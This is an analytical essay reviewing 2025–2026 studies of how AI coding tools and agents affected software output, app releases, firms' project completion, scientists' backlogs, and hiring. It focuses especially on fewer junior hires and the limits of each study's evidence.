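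Demirer and colleagues measured how activity at these stages changed for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, after they began using AI. They looked at three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. A supervised agent edits files and runs tests while the programmer watches. An autonomous agent takes on a whole task and submits a pull request. The table gives the percentage increase in weekly activity five to seven months after adoption.

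| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,630 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 180 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 150 |
| Repositories worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 50 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured | 30 |

Of these measures, the number of repositories is the closest to scope expansion. Developers worked on about 50 per cent more projects and published about 30 per cent more releases, so they attempted more, but the increase was much smaller than the growth in code suggests. Some of the additional projects may have already existed and been new only to the developer.

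The last column adds up effects from different groups of people. The autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025, so no single group increased its commits by 180 per cent. The figures also average each developer's percentage change, which gives occasional programmers as much weight as prolific ones. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active, who write most of the code.

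Programmers often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and had submitted a pull request on the same date a year earlier. Going back a year also excluded developers who were using AI without any public sign of it. They also ran the same comparison on two non-AI tools. A paid GitHub plan had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer, raised them by 23 per cent. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain an increase of 109 per cent.

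The figures for releases are less certain. They cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting the tool, so they miss anyone who published their first release with AI's help. They also vary among supervised agents. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code published 29 per cent more releases, while the estimated increases for GitHub's own agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. The data come from public repositories, so they leave out software that companies write for their own use. If a ten-person firm used AI to build its first custom software, as Levie expects many to do, this study would not count it.

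### Why so much code adds so few releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, which treats software development as a chain of stages. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra review, and the higher the elasticity, the more easily plentiful code can make up for scarce reviewers. They estimate a low elasticity of 0.25.

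A version with only two inputs shows what such a low elasticity implies. Let A be the work that AI speeds up and H the work that people still do unaided, with both equal to one at the start and equally important:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Suppose AI multiplies A by 2.8, the combined increase in commits, while H stays the same. Then A⁻³ falls to about 0.046, the sum in brackets falls from 1 to about 0.52, and output rises to 1.24 times its starting level. If A became unlimited, A⁻³ would fall to zero and output would reach only 1.26 times that level. This is an illustration, not an estimate by Demirer and colleagues, whose chain has six stages with unequal weights.

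In the same example, once A reaches 2.8, ten per cent more AI-aided work raises output by about 0.4 per cent, while ten per cent more human work raises it by about 9.5 per cent. A firm that responds to faster coding by dismissing people who could review code would therefore cut the input it is short of.

Demirer and colleagues fitted their full model to the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps with only the first stage. At each later stage, the best fit gave a weight of 0.75 to what arrived from the previous stage and 0.25 to new effort. Applying their formula with these rounded values gives the predictions below.

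| Stage | Predicted increase | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | starting point | 228% |
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Repositories worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The fit is good for a model with two adjustable numbers, but other factors could produce a similar pattern. AI tends to write wordier code, which would inflate the line count without adding anything useful. Demirer and colleagues reply that wordiness cannot explain why the increase keeps shrinking between commits and releases, since neither is counted by length.

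With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about nine per cent. Supervised agents raised them by 20 per cent. This is consistent with the model because agents also help with later stages, such as organising changes and preparing pull requests. The limit on output therefore moves to later stages as AI takes on more of the process.

### New apps and few users

Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four software marketplaces and found increases in most of them. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on the Google Play Store had long been declining, reached a low of about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and then recovered to 60,000. SourceForge, an older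 site for desktop software, showed little change. More releases matter only if people use them, which these counts don't measure.

In the three stores where they could measure use, they then added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months. The totals were roughly stable on Apple and Google Play and continued to fall on Chrome. A larger share of new products also found almost no audience. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent.

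One explanation is that the additional apps are not very good. AI speeds up the coding, but somebody still has to test an app, polish it and adapt it to what people want. The other is that the apps are as good as earlier ones, but people have limited attention and few ways of discovering new software. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which is right. AI that was better at testing and design would help in the first case, but in the second it would mostly add to the competition for the same users. Three months may also be too short for a good app to become known.

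The figures do not quite establish Demirer and colleagues' further conclusion that the new apps did not match people's particular needs better, which they base on a larger share of apps going almost unused. The share of Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, so more apps reached ten ratings than before if the number of new apps rose by more than half. That number had roughly doubled by April 2026. Some users may have found a niche app that suited them better, even though total use did not rise.

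Someone with a growth mindset about work, too, should expect the average value of new projects to fall, because cheaper work lets people take on projects they used to reject. If an app costs almost nothing to make, people will make even apps of very little value. Counting projects therefore exaggerates how much AI has added, and the exaggeration grows as the cost falls.

In research that Demirer and colleagues cite, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that AI tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. Many of the AI-written books had few readers, but the benefits to those readers added up, which does not seem to have happened with apps. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam found that AI greatly increased the supply of images in a stock image marketplace but also pushed out existing sellers, so some of the growth came at their expense.

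### Inside companies

Companies write a lot of software that never reaches GitHub's public pages or an app store. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used the internal records of 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track their engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. They argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and trials took, not on how fast the firm was growing.

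After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code, made 20 per cent more commits and submitted 23 per cent more pull requests. Earlier AI assistants, which only suggested code, had raised these measures by 5 to 12 per cent, though only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work using Jira, a program many companies use to plan projects. Each "issue" in Jira is a piece of work that the team closes once the code is in use, and each "epic" is a whole project or feature. Firms did not finish significantly more of either after adopting agents, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Firms might have been finishing bigger issues instead of more of them, so Chen and Stratton trained a program to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no sign that issues had grown.

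The extra code was held up in review. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision, which suggests that both the amount of code and the work it needed had increased.

Completed epics are probably the most direct measure available of whether companies are carrying out more projects, and they showed no clear increase by March 2026. The data are still consistent with a modest rise, such as eight per cent. The estimates also average over everyone at a firm that adopted AI, including engineers who hardly used it.

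Chen and Stratton found no detectable change in employment either. Using LinkedIn profiles, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in a firm's total workforce. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise, and they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent. On this evidence, agents had changed how engineers spent their time before they had much effect on how many projects firms finished or how many people firms employed.

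### The company that asked for twice as much

One software company got much larger increases. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers' average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

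The order itself had little immediate effect. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimate that AI had multiplied their output by about 1.5 by the end. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected all developers at once. AI may have caused some of that too, through better models or automated review, so they estimate the full effect at between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

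The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues had no records of completed issues, so they cannot tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code, or how much the extra code achieved.

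The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, so the doubling per engineer did not come from fewer engineers producing the same output. It also implies that about 50 per cent more people were submitting code. Some may have been new hires and others managers, whose output rose by 86 per cent when they adopted AI, the largest increase of any group. The number of repositories also grew, from about 500 in 2024 to more than 1,000 in 2026. AI's effect was concentrated in the newer repositories and was too small to distinguish from zero in those created before 2022. AI therefore seems to have helped this company more to start new software than to change its older software, although one product can use many repositories, so a new repository is not always a new product.

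The company gave much of its code review to AI, which avoided some of the delay that Chen and Stratton observed. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. Automated reviews rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that the company had to reverse did not rise, but that measure would miss faults that take months to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain.

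He and his colleagues regard the company as close to an ideal case, so its results are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical. It put no limit on spending on AI tools, and its bill for Claude Code reached $856 per developer a month.

The studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues credit better AI models, because the increase in commits among early users of Claude Code jumped after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. A study by He and colleagues found that gains rose with each developer's accumulated use, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of their colleagues when new models came out. But by then the study had few developers without AI for comparison. If better models are the main cause, companies that adopted AI early and late should both see larger gains from the tools available at the end of 2026,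 whereas if practice is the main cause, late adopters will first need more time using AI.

### Tasks that people had left undone

Code records measure how much people produced, but not how much of it they would have done without AI. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it (Anthropic, 2025). They also reported using Claude in 59 per cent of their work. If both percentages measure work in the same way, about 16 per cent of all their work would not have been done without Claude.

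Their examples include interactive charts of data, documentation, extra testing and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. Some fixed what they called "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly organised code that they had put up with for years. In Anthropic's usage records, 8.6 per cent of the tasks people gave Claude Code were fixes of this kind, which supports this part of the account. Like the draperies in Bessen's story about cloth, these tasks are real uses that became worthwhile once the cost fell, but they mattered less than what people were already doing.

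The 27 per cent is self-reported, and respondents had to imagine what they would have done without a tool they use every day. They also work for the company that sells it. Anthropic mentions research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. People may be just as unreliable at judging which tasks they would have skipped without it. The survey is also dated, because Claude has become much more capable since.

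At Anthropic people also took on work outside their own specialities. Engineers who normally worked on databases and servers built user interfaces, and researchers made their own visualisations. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, saw the same thing during an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees, reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2026. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks, mostly without being asked. Engineers then spent more time reviewing and correcting their colleagues' work.

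Ranganathan and Ye observed and interviewed people at one company, with no similar company for comparison, so they cannot say how common this is. But they noticed that employees were absorbing work that might once have justified hiring another person, which would not show up in counts of code. A designer who builds a prototype with AI widens the range of what the company attempts, but also removes one reason to employ another engineer.

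### Ideas waiting for a laboratory

In science, AI seems to have increased the number of possible projects more than the number completed. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown over the past two years, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said the main obstacle in their research had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data.

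These answers are self-reports too. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI. Most of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI. But a growing backlog is not an especially flattering result for an AI company, and it fits what the weak-link model predicts when thinking becomes easier and experiments do not.

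A growing backlog of untested hypotheses is good evidence that scientists are not running out of things to do. It is weaker evidence that they are taking on more projects, because nobody has tested those hypotheses yet. Whether the backlog leads to more jobs depends on funding. A laboratory with a larger grant could hire technicians to work through it, while one with a fixed budget can only choose more carefully among its ideas.

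Researchers can test more of their ideas when the experiments run on a computer. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that its researchers were running a record number of experiments each. But every simulation and every call to an AI model costs money, so researchers must still choose which ideas to test and when to stop. Biologists face a harder limit. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built entirely virtual automated laboratories, told Hall that machines can so far carry out mainly some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

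Scientists can also test more ideas but from a narrower range. The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported a shift towards safer questions, but also more insights from other fields. The title of a 2026 *Nature* paper by Hao and colleagues, cited in The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*, states that AI tools increase scientists' impact but "contract science's focus".

The way scientists use AI suggests one possible reason. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Those looking for a research direction often asked the AI to propose one. If thousands of scientists ask the same model similar questions, they may get similar suggestions. Those in the study who already had a specific question usually supplied their own idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it,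 which carries less risk of scientists converging on the same topics.

### The extra work that AI creates

Some of the work people do with AI exists only because of AI. Codreanu told Hall that 89 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. At Anthropic, some engineers spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled, and those written with AI took about 20 per cent longer to get through human review than similar ones written without it.

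People can also use AI to produce reports and code that nobody needed. This is closer to Parkinson's law, and it is harder to measure than checking because unneeded output looks the same as useful output. Neither checking nor unneeded output should count as scope expansion, though both can raise the number of commits, documents or hours.

Extra checking can even reduce what an organisation finishes. Suppose each of the firm's ten projects takes 600 hours of writing and 400 hours of review, done by separate people. AI cuts the writing to 200 hours, but the review now takes 500. In their 6,000 hours the writers can now draft 30 projects, but in their 4,000 hours the reviewers can check only eight, so the firm starts far more projects than before but finishes fewer. If writers can move into review, the firm can finish 14 projects in the same 10,000 hours. If it wants only ten, it now needs 7,000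 hours.

Mert Demirer gives managers similar advice in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* He suggests making each team smaller, since AI lets fewer people write the same code, and moving the freed resources to the stages that delay projects, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Managers can retrain some developers or hire new people for those stages. They can also keep all their developers in their current roles and form more teams, which could take on more projects.

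## Hiring and employment where AI is used (2025–2026)

A software company that gets more code from each developer can form more teams or employ fewer people, and its code records do not show which it did. Economists have begun to find out by comparing firms' AI spending with their staffing. So far, job growth appears mainly at small technology firms, while many larger companies say they are hiring less.

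### Firms that spend heavily on AI

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, followed 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. They used spending records from Ramp, which issues company cards and pays bills for businesses, and staffing estimates that Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They then separated the heaviest spenders, roughly the top third by early AI spending per employee, from the rest.

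| | Never adopted | Lighter spenders | Heaviest spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount beforehand | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Typical growth in headcount over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Early AI spending per employee per month | none | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Estimated change in headcount after adoption | not applicable | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |

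The last row compares each group of adopters with firms that spent about as heavily on AI but started later. Over the two years after adoption, the heaviest spenders employed an average of 10.2 per cent more people and 12 per cent more entry-level staff. The difference grew from two per cent after three months to seven per cent after six months and 21 per cent after a year.

The title of HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* is accurate, but the reason may be that growing firms buy more AI. The heaviest spenders were already growing by 8.9 per cent a year, and more than a third of adopters had venture capital, compared with about a tenth of firms that never adopted. Because of differences like these, Kharazian and colleagues compared adopters with firms that adopted later.

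That choice deals with lasting differences between firms, but not with differences in timing. Suppose a start-up raises $5 million in March, buys AI tools in April and hires ten people over the following year, and a similar start-up does the same a year later. Comparing the two would attribute to AI the hiring that the investment funded. The check on earlier trends also leaves some doubt, because in three of the 11 months tested before adoption, the heaviest spenders' headcount differed significantly from that of the later adopters. Chance would usually produce at most one such month.

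The amounts of money also suggest that something besides AI contributed to the hiring. A heavy spender with 27 employees paid about $900 a month for AI at first, or $11,000 a year. Ten per cent more staff would mean nearly three extra people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at the average salary in these firms. AI can be worth far more than its price, but a firm that adds $340,000 to its payroll probably has other reasons to expect growth.

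For some firms, AI spending may be a result of growth. The study counts payments for computing power and access to AI models, and a start-up selling an AI product needs more of both as it wins customers. The only industry group with a significant gain was Information, which includes software and internet firms. Headcount there rose by 13.4 per cent among the heaviest spenders.

Demirer and colleagues checked for a similar problem by testing whether programmers also produced more after adopting tools unrelated to AI. Ramp's records cover other purchases, so economists could test whether headcount also rises after a firm buys new accounting software. If it does, much of the ten per cent reflects growth that was already under way.

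Even if AI caused the whole gain, the heaviest spenders employ too few people for it to reveal much about employment in general. The average headcounts imply that they employed about 44,000 people when they adopted AI, while the lighter spenders employed about 770,000. A gain of ten per cent at the heaviest spenders is about 4,500 jobs, and a fall of 0.6 per cent at the lighter spenders is about 4,600. That fall is indistinguishable from zero, so these figures do not show that the two cancelled out. But a fall of two or three per cent at the lighter spenders, which the study cannot rule out, would outweigh all the jobs gained at the heaviest.

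Kharazian and colleagues conclude that their results counter predictions of broad job loss from AI. The results are good evidence that firms can use AI heavily and still hire, including at entry level. They do not show that AI creates jobs overall, partly because the study does not measure how much firms using AI grow by taking business from competitors.

### Companies that grow and hire less

*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews with 58 of the company's American customers, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. They found that most uses of AI added value by increasing output rather than cutting costs. About half of these sped up or extended existing work, and the other half improved products and services or created new ones.

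Most of these companies were therefore attempting more, but *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds said they had reduced hiring because of AI. Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Ten had hired more people, mainly to introduce the AI tools.

Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without hiring the staff they would otherwise have needed. One company used an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent. Another decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves.

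A company can expand its work, employ more people and still hire fewer than it would have hired without AI. Suppose the firm with ten projects had planned to grow to 16 before it acquired a tool that cuts the hours per project by 30 per cent. Lower costs make four more projects worth doing, so it grows to 20 instead.

| | Today | Planned, without the tool | Actual, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
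| Projects | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Hours per project | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Total hours | 10,000 | 16,000 | 14,000 |
| People working 2,000 hours a year | 5 | 8 | 7 |

The firm doubles its projects and hires two people. Its managers can truthfully say that AI helped them do more, that nobody lost a job and that they hired less because of AI. An economist who looked only at the firm's payroll would see 40 per cent growth but would miss the eighth job, which existed only in a plan the firm never carried out.

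A company can also shrink by not replacing people who resign, which accounted for about a third of the reductions in Anthropic's study. If a tenth of a 1,000-person company's staff leave each year, it has to hire 100 people to stay the same size. If it hires 70, it shrinks by three per cent in a year without laying anyone off. This most affects people outside the company who are looking for work.

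Reduced hiring can thus be widespread while few companies report that AI has made them smaller. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 14 per cent of respondents said AI had reduced employment at their organisation and two-thirds reported little or no change. A company that hired two people instead of three would not be among the 14 per cent.

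The interviews do not show how common any of this is, because Anthropic's researchers chose the companies for variety and all of them buy Claude from Anthropic. Managers also cannot know exactly how many people their companies would have hired without AI. Many of the companies had also cut back on contractors, especially abroad, and those cuts would not appear among their own layoffs or in American employment figures.

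Growth alone cannot explain why the interviews and the Ramp study differ, because Kharazian and colleagues compared companies that adopted AI with companies that adopted it later, instead of with their own past. If the heaviest spenders had grown but hired less because of AI, a fair comparison would have shown a negative effect. The findings may differ because the two studies cover different kinds of company. The companies with clear gains in the Ramp study had an average of 27 employees, while Anthropic interviewed its enterprise customers, which ranged from start-ups to century-old firms.

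*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives and found a similar division. Larger companies were more likely to expect AI to reduce routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones were more likely to expect to add technical jobs. A large company may have hundreds of people doing the same task, so automating it saves several salaries. In a firm of ten people, the same tool may save each person an hour a day, which they can use for new work but which is hard to turn into one fewer employee.

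### Fewer juniors at Anthropic

Anthropic has also published figures on its own employees. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that the company produces more code per person, closes more sales per salesperson and processes more contracts than before its staff began using AI agents. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that the company has roughly tripled in size and hires more technical staff than it used to. But between early 2025 and 2026, juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent of its technical hires, and from 21 to 14 per cent of its technical staff.

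A company can employ more juniors even as their share of staff falls. If Anthropic's technical staff also tripled, from 100 people to 300, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 21 to 42. The junior share of hires matters more to someone looking for a first job. When it falls from 27 to 9 per cent, the company has to hire three times as many technical people to take on the same number of juniors.

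In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because they used AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. Other causes are possible. A fast-growing company may want experienced people who can start work immediately, and a well-known AI company can attract them.

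The weak-link model helps explain why a company would hire more people but fewer juniors. By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees supervised directly were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. People had become the slow stage, so Anthropic had reason to hire more of them, but mainly those who could judge the agents' work. Its hiring managers began to put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise.

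Employees also spent more time on coordination. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the median employee spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier. The share of working time spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

Outside researchers doubted Anthropic's motives because it was about to sell shares to the public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises their comments to the Guardian. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said that Anthropic was writing as a company looking for investors and that no outside auditor had assessed the study. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "shortsighted" to hire fewer beginners while giving some software development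 to AI.

Posada's criticism applies most to the productivity claims. To test them, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and acknowledged that adoption was not random. Engineers with more code to write may have adopted agents first. The decline in junior hiring is a simple count from personnel records, so it is harder to get wrong, though it could still appeal to investors as a sign that Claude can do beginners' work.

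Baker's criticism resembles Chapman's argument about working hours. Training beginners is expensive, and they may leave for a competitor once they are useful. Each company can save money by hiring people others have trained, but if every company does this, they will all run short of experienced staff. Neely likewise warns that a company that stops hiring juniors for five years will not have mid-level experts in ten.

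### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records suggest that beginners' job prospects have also worsened elsewhere. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used data from ADP, a company that processes wages for American employers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks an AI model could do or help with. Software development and customer service ranked high, while jobs such as nursing aide ranked low.

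Fortune (2025) reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent, relative to the least exposed, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Kharazian and colleagues give a figure of about 16 per cent from a later version of the study. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people.

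A relative decline of 16 per cent can occur with or without a fall in the number of exposed jobs. Employers could have cut 16 of every 100 exposed jobs while other young people's jobs held steady, or kept all 100 while employment in the less exposed jobs grew by 19 per cent. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment did fall, and by July 2025 it was nearly a fifth below its late-2022 peak.

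The main objection is that job markets in AI-exposed occupations were already deteriorating before the release of ChatGPT, as Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University told the Guardian, according to Bot Mutiny. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates from near zero in March 2022, eight months before the release, and had taken them above five per cent by the middle of 2023. Higher rates especially hurt technology firms, because investors became less willing to fund companies whose profits lay years ahead. Many of those firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic. A 2022 change in American tax law made software development more expensive by requiring firms to deduct its cost over several years.

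Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen anticipated some of this. They compared young people in exposed and unexposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, so a firm-wide hiring freeze caused by interest rates would not produce the gap they found. The gap remained when they excluded technology occupations. But a firm short of money may stop hiring junior analysts before it stops hiring receptionists, whether or not it uses AI, and this would appear in their comparison as an effect of exposure.

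The study also lacked data on which firms had adopted AI, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge as a major limitation. Two firms with the same mix of jobs get the same exposure score even if one has never bought an AI tool. Exposure scores also overstate use. According to Anthropic, an AI model could in theory help with 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90 per cent in office and administrative jobs. But the company's usage records showed meaningful use of Claude for only 33 per cent of the computing and mathematical tasks.

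The Ramp study supplies the missing data on adoption, and its results for young workers are mixed. Entry-level workers' share of staff rose by 1.1 percentage points at the companies that spent the most on AI but fell by 0.5 points at those that spent less, which employ far more people. The fall is small, but it is what one would expect if ordinary companies hired fewer beginners because of AI.

Together, these studies make it likely that employers in occupations exposed to AI have become less willing to hire beginners, and AI is plausibly part of the reason. It cannot explain the first months of the decline, when few firms made much use of it. A better test of its role is whether the gap keeps widening as AI improves and the effects of higher interest rates and pandemic hiring fade.

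### Software developers, radiologists and translators

AI can draft code, read scans and translate text, so all three occupations looked vulnerable. Their employment has since moved in different directions.

Demand for software appears to rise strongly when software becomes cheaper to make. The heaviest spenders in the Ramp study employed 7.3 per cent more engineers after adopting AI, and 6.3 per cent more at entry level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million software developers, testers and quality analysts in 2024 and forecast growth of 15 per cent by 2034. But it expected a six per cent fall among computer programmers, a much smaller group who mainly write code to other people's designs. Forecasts made before AI agents became common deserve little weight. Chen and Stratton's records are also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable fall in engineers at firms that use agents.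 The evidence on developers therefore only partly fits a strong rise in demand, since the work has expanded but beginners have had more trouble finding jobs.

Radiologists best fit the view that automation expands what organisations attempt. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, four per cent more than in 2024. Vacancy rates were at record highs, and average pay was $520,000, about 48 per cent more than in 2015. Hospitals would not compete so hard for radiologists if faster reading of scans had left radiologists short of work.

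But the shortage also reflects an ageing population and the years it takes to train a doctor. Rules on medical liability and insurance usually keep a person responsible for the diagnosis. The radiologists' experience shows that demand for their work can exceed supply even when a tool speeds up one task, but not what would happen if hospitals could use AI readings without a radiologist.

Machine translation appears to have increased demand for translation much more than demand for translators. People use free machine translation for web pages, menus and messages that nobody would have paid a translator to translate. In *Lost in Translation*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American local labour markets and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that without machine translation, about 28,000 more translator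 jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023.

Machines did nearly all the extra translation, because readers who only wanted the gist did not need a person to check it. The jobs translators missed out on were mostly never created, which is harder to notice than layoffs. Employers have kept their radiology staff because a person still has to take responsibility for each result.

### Unemployment across the economy

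If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen most in the occupations that use it most. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, tested this with a measure they call observed exposure. It combines the tasks AI models could do with the tasks people use Claude for at work, and gives more weight to uses that automate a task completely. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those whose jobs showed no exposure.

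Massenkoff and McCrory found that unemployment had not risen systematically since the release of ChatGPT among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. They also found tentative evidence that fewer people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in those occupations. TechInformed notes that Anthropic had to correct the chart behind the finding on young workers three days after publication because its labels were reversed.

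The two results are compatible. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, stay at university or stop looking, and the unemployment figures would not include an unemployed programmer in any of those cases. Low unemployment is therefore much better evidence against mass layoffs than against reduced hiring.

Denmark has more complete records than the United States. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of AI chatbots in 2023 and 2024, then linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates ruled out average effects of more than one per cent.

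People who used chatbots reported saving about three per cent of their working time, so a large effect would have been surprising. At that rate, a firm that pays for 10,000 hours of work a year would save 300 hours, less than a sixth of one person's job. The Danish study is strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but it ends before companies began giving whole tasks to AI agents.

More recent American figures are mixed. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact" on the labour market so far. Unemployment in June was 4.2 per cent, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people (Fortune, 2026). Another Fortune (2026) article reported that employers unexpectedly cut 23,000 jobs in July. In November they cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, yet unemployment was only 4.0 per cent (HRD America,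 December 2026). Unemployment can fall while employers cut jobs if enough people retire, leave the country or stop looking for work.

### White-collar jobs that never appeared

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

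The estimate assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. White-collar employment grew before the pandemic, when interest rates were very low, and its growth might have slowed even without AI. The decline also began in early 2023, when few companies used AI for much more than trials, so something else must have started it.

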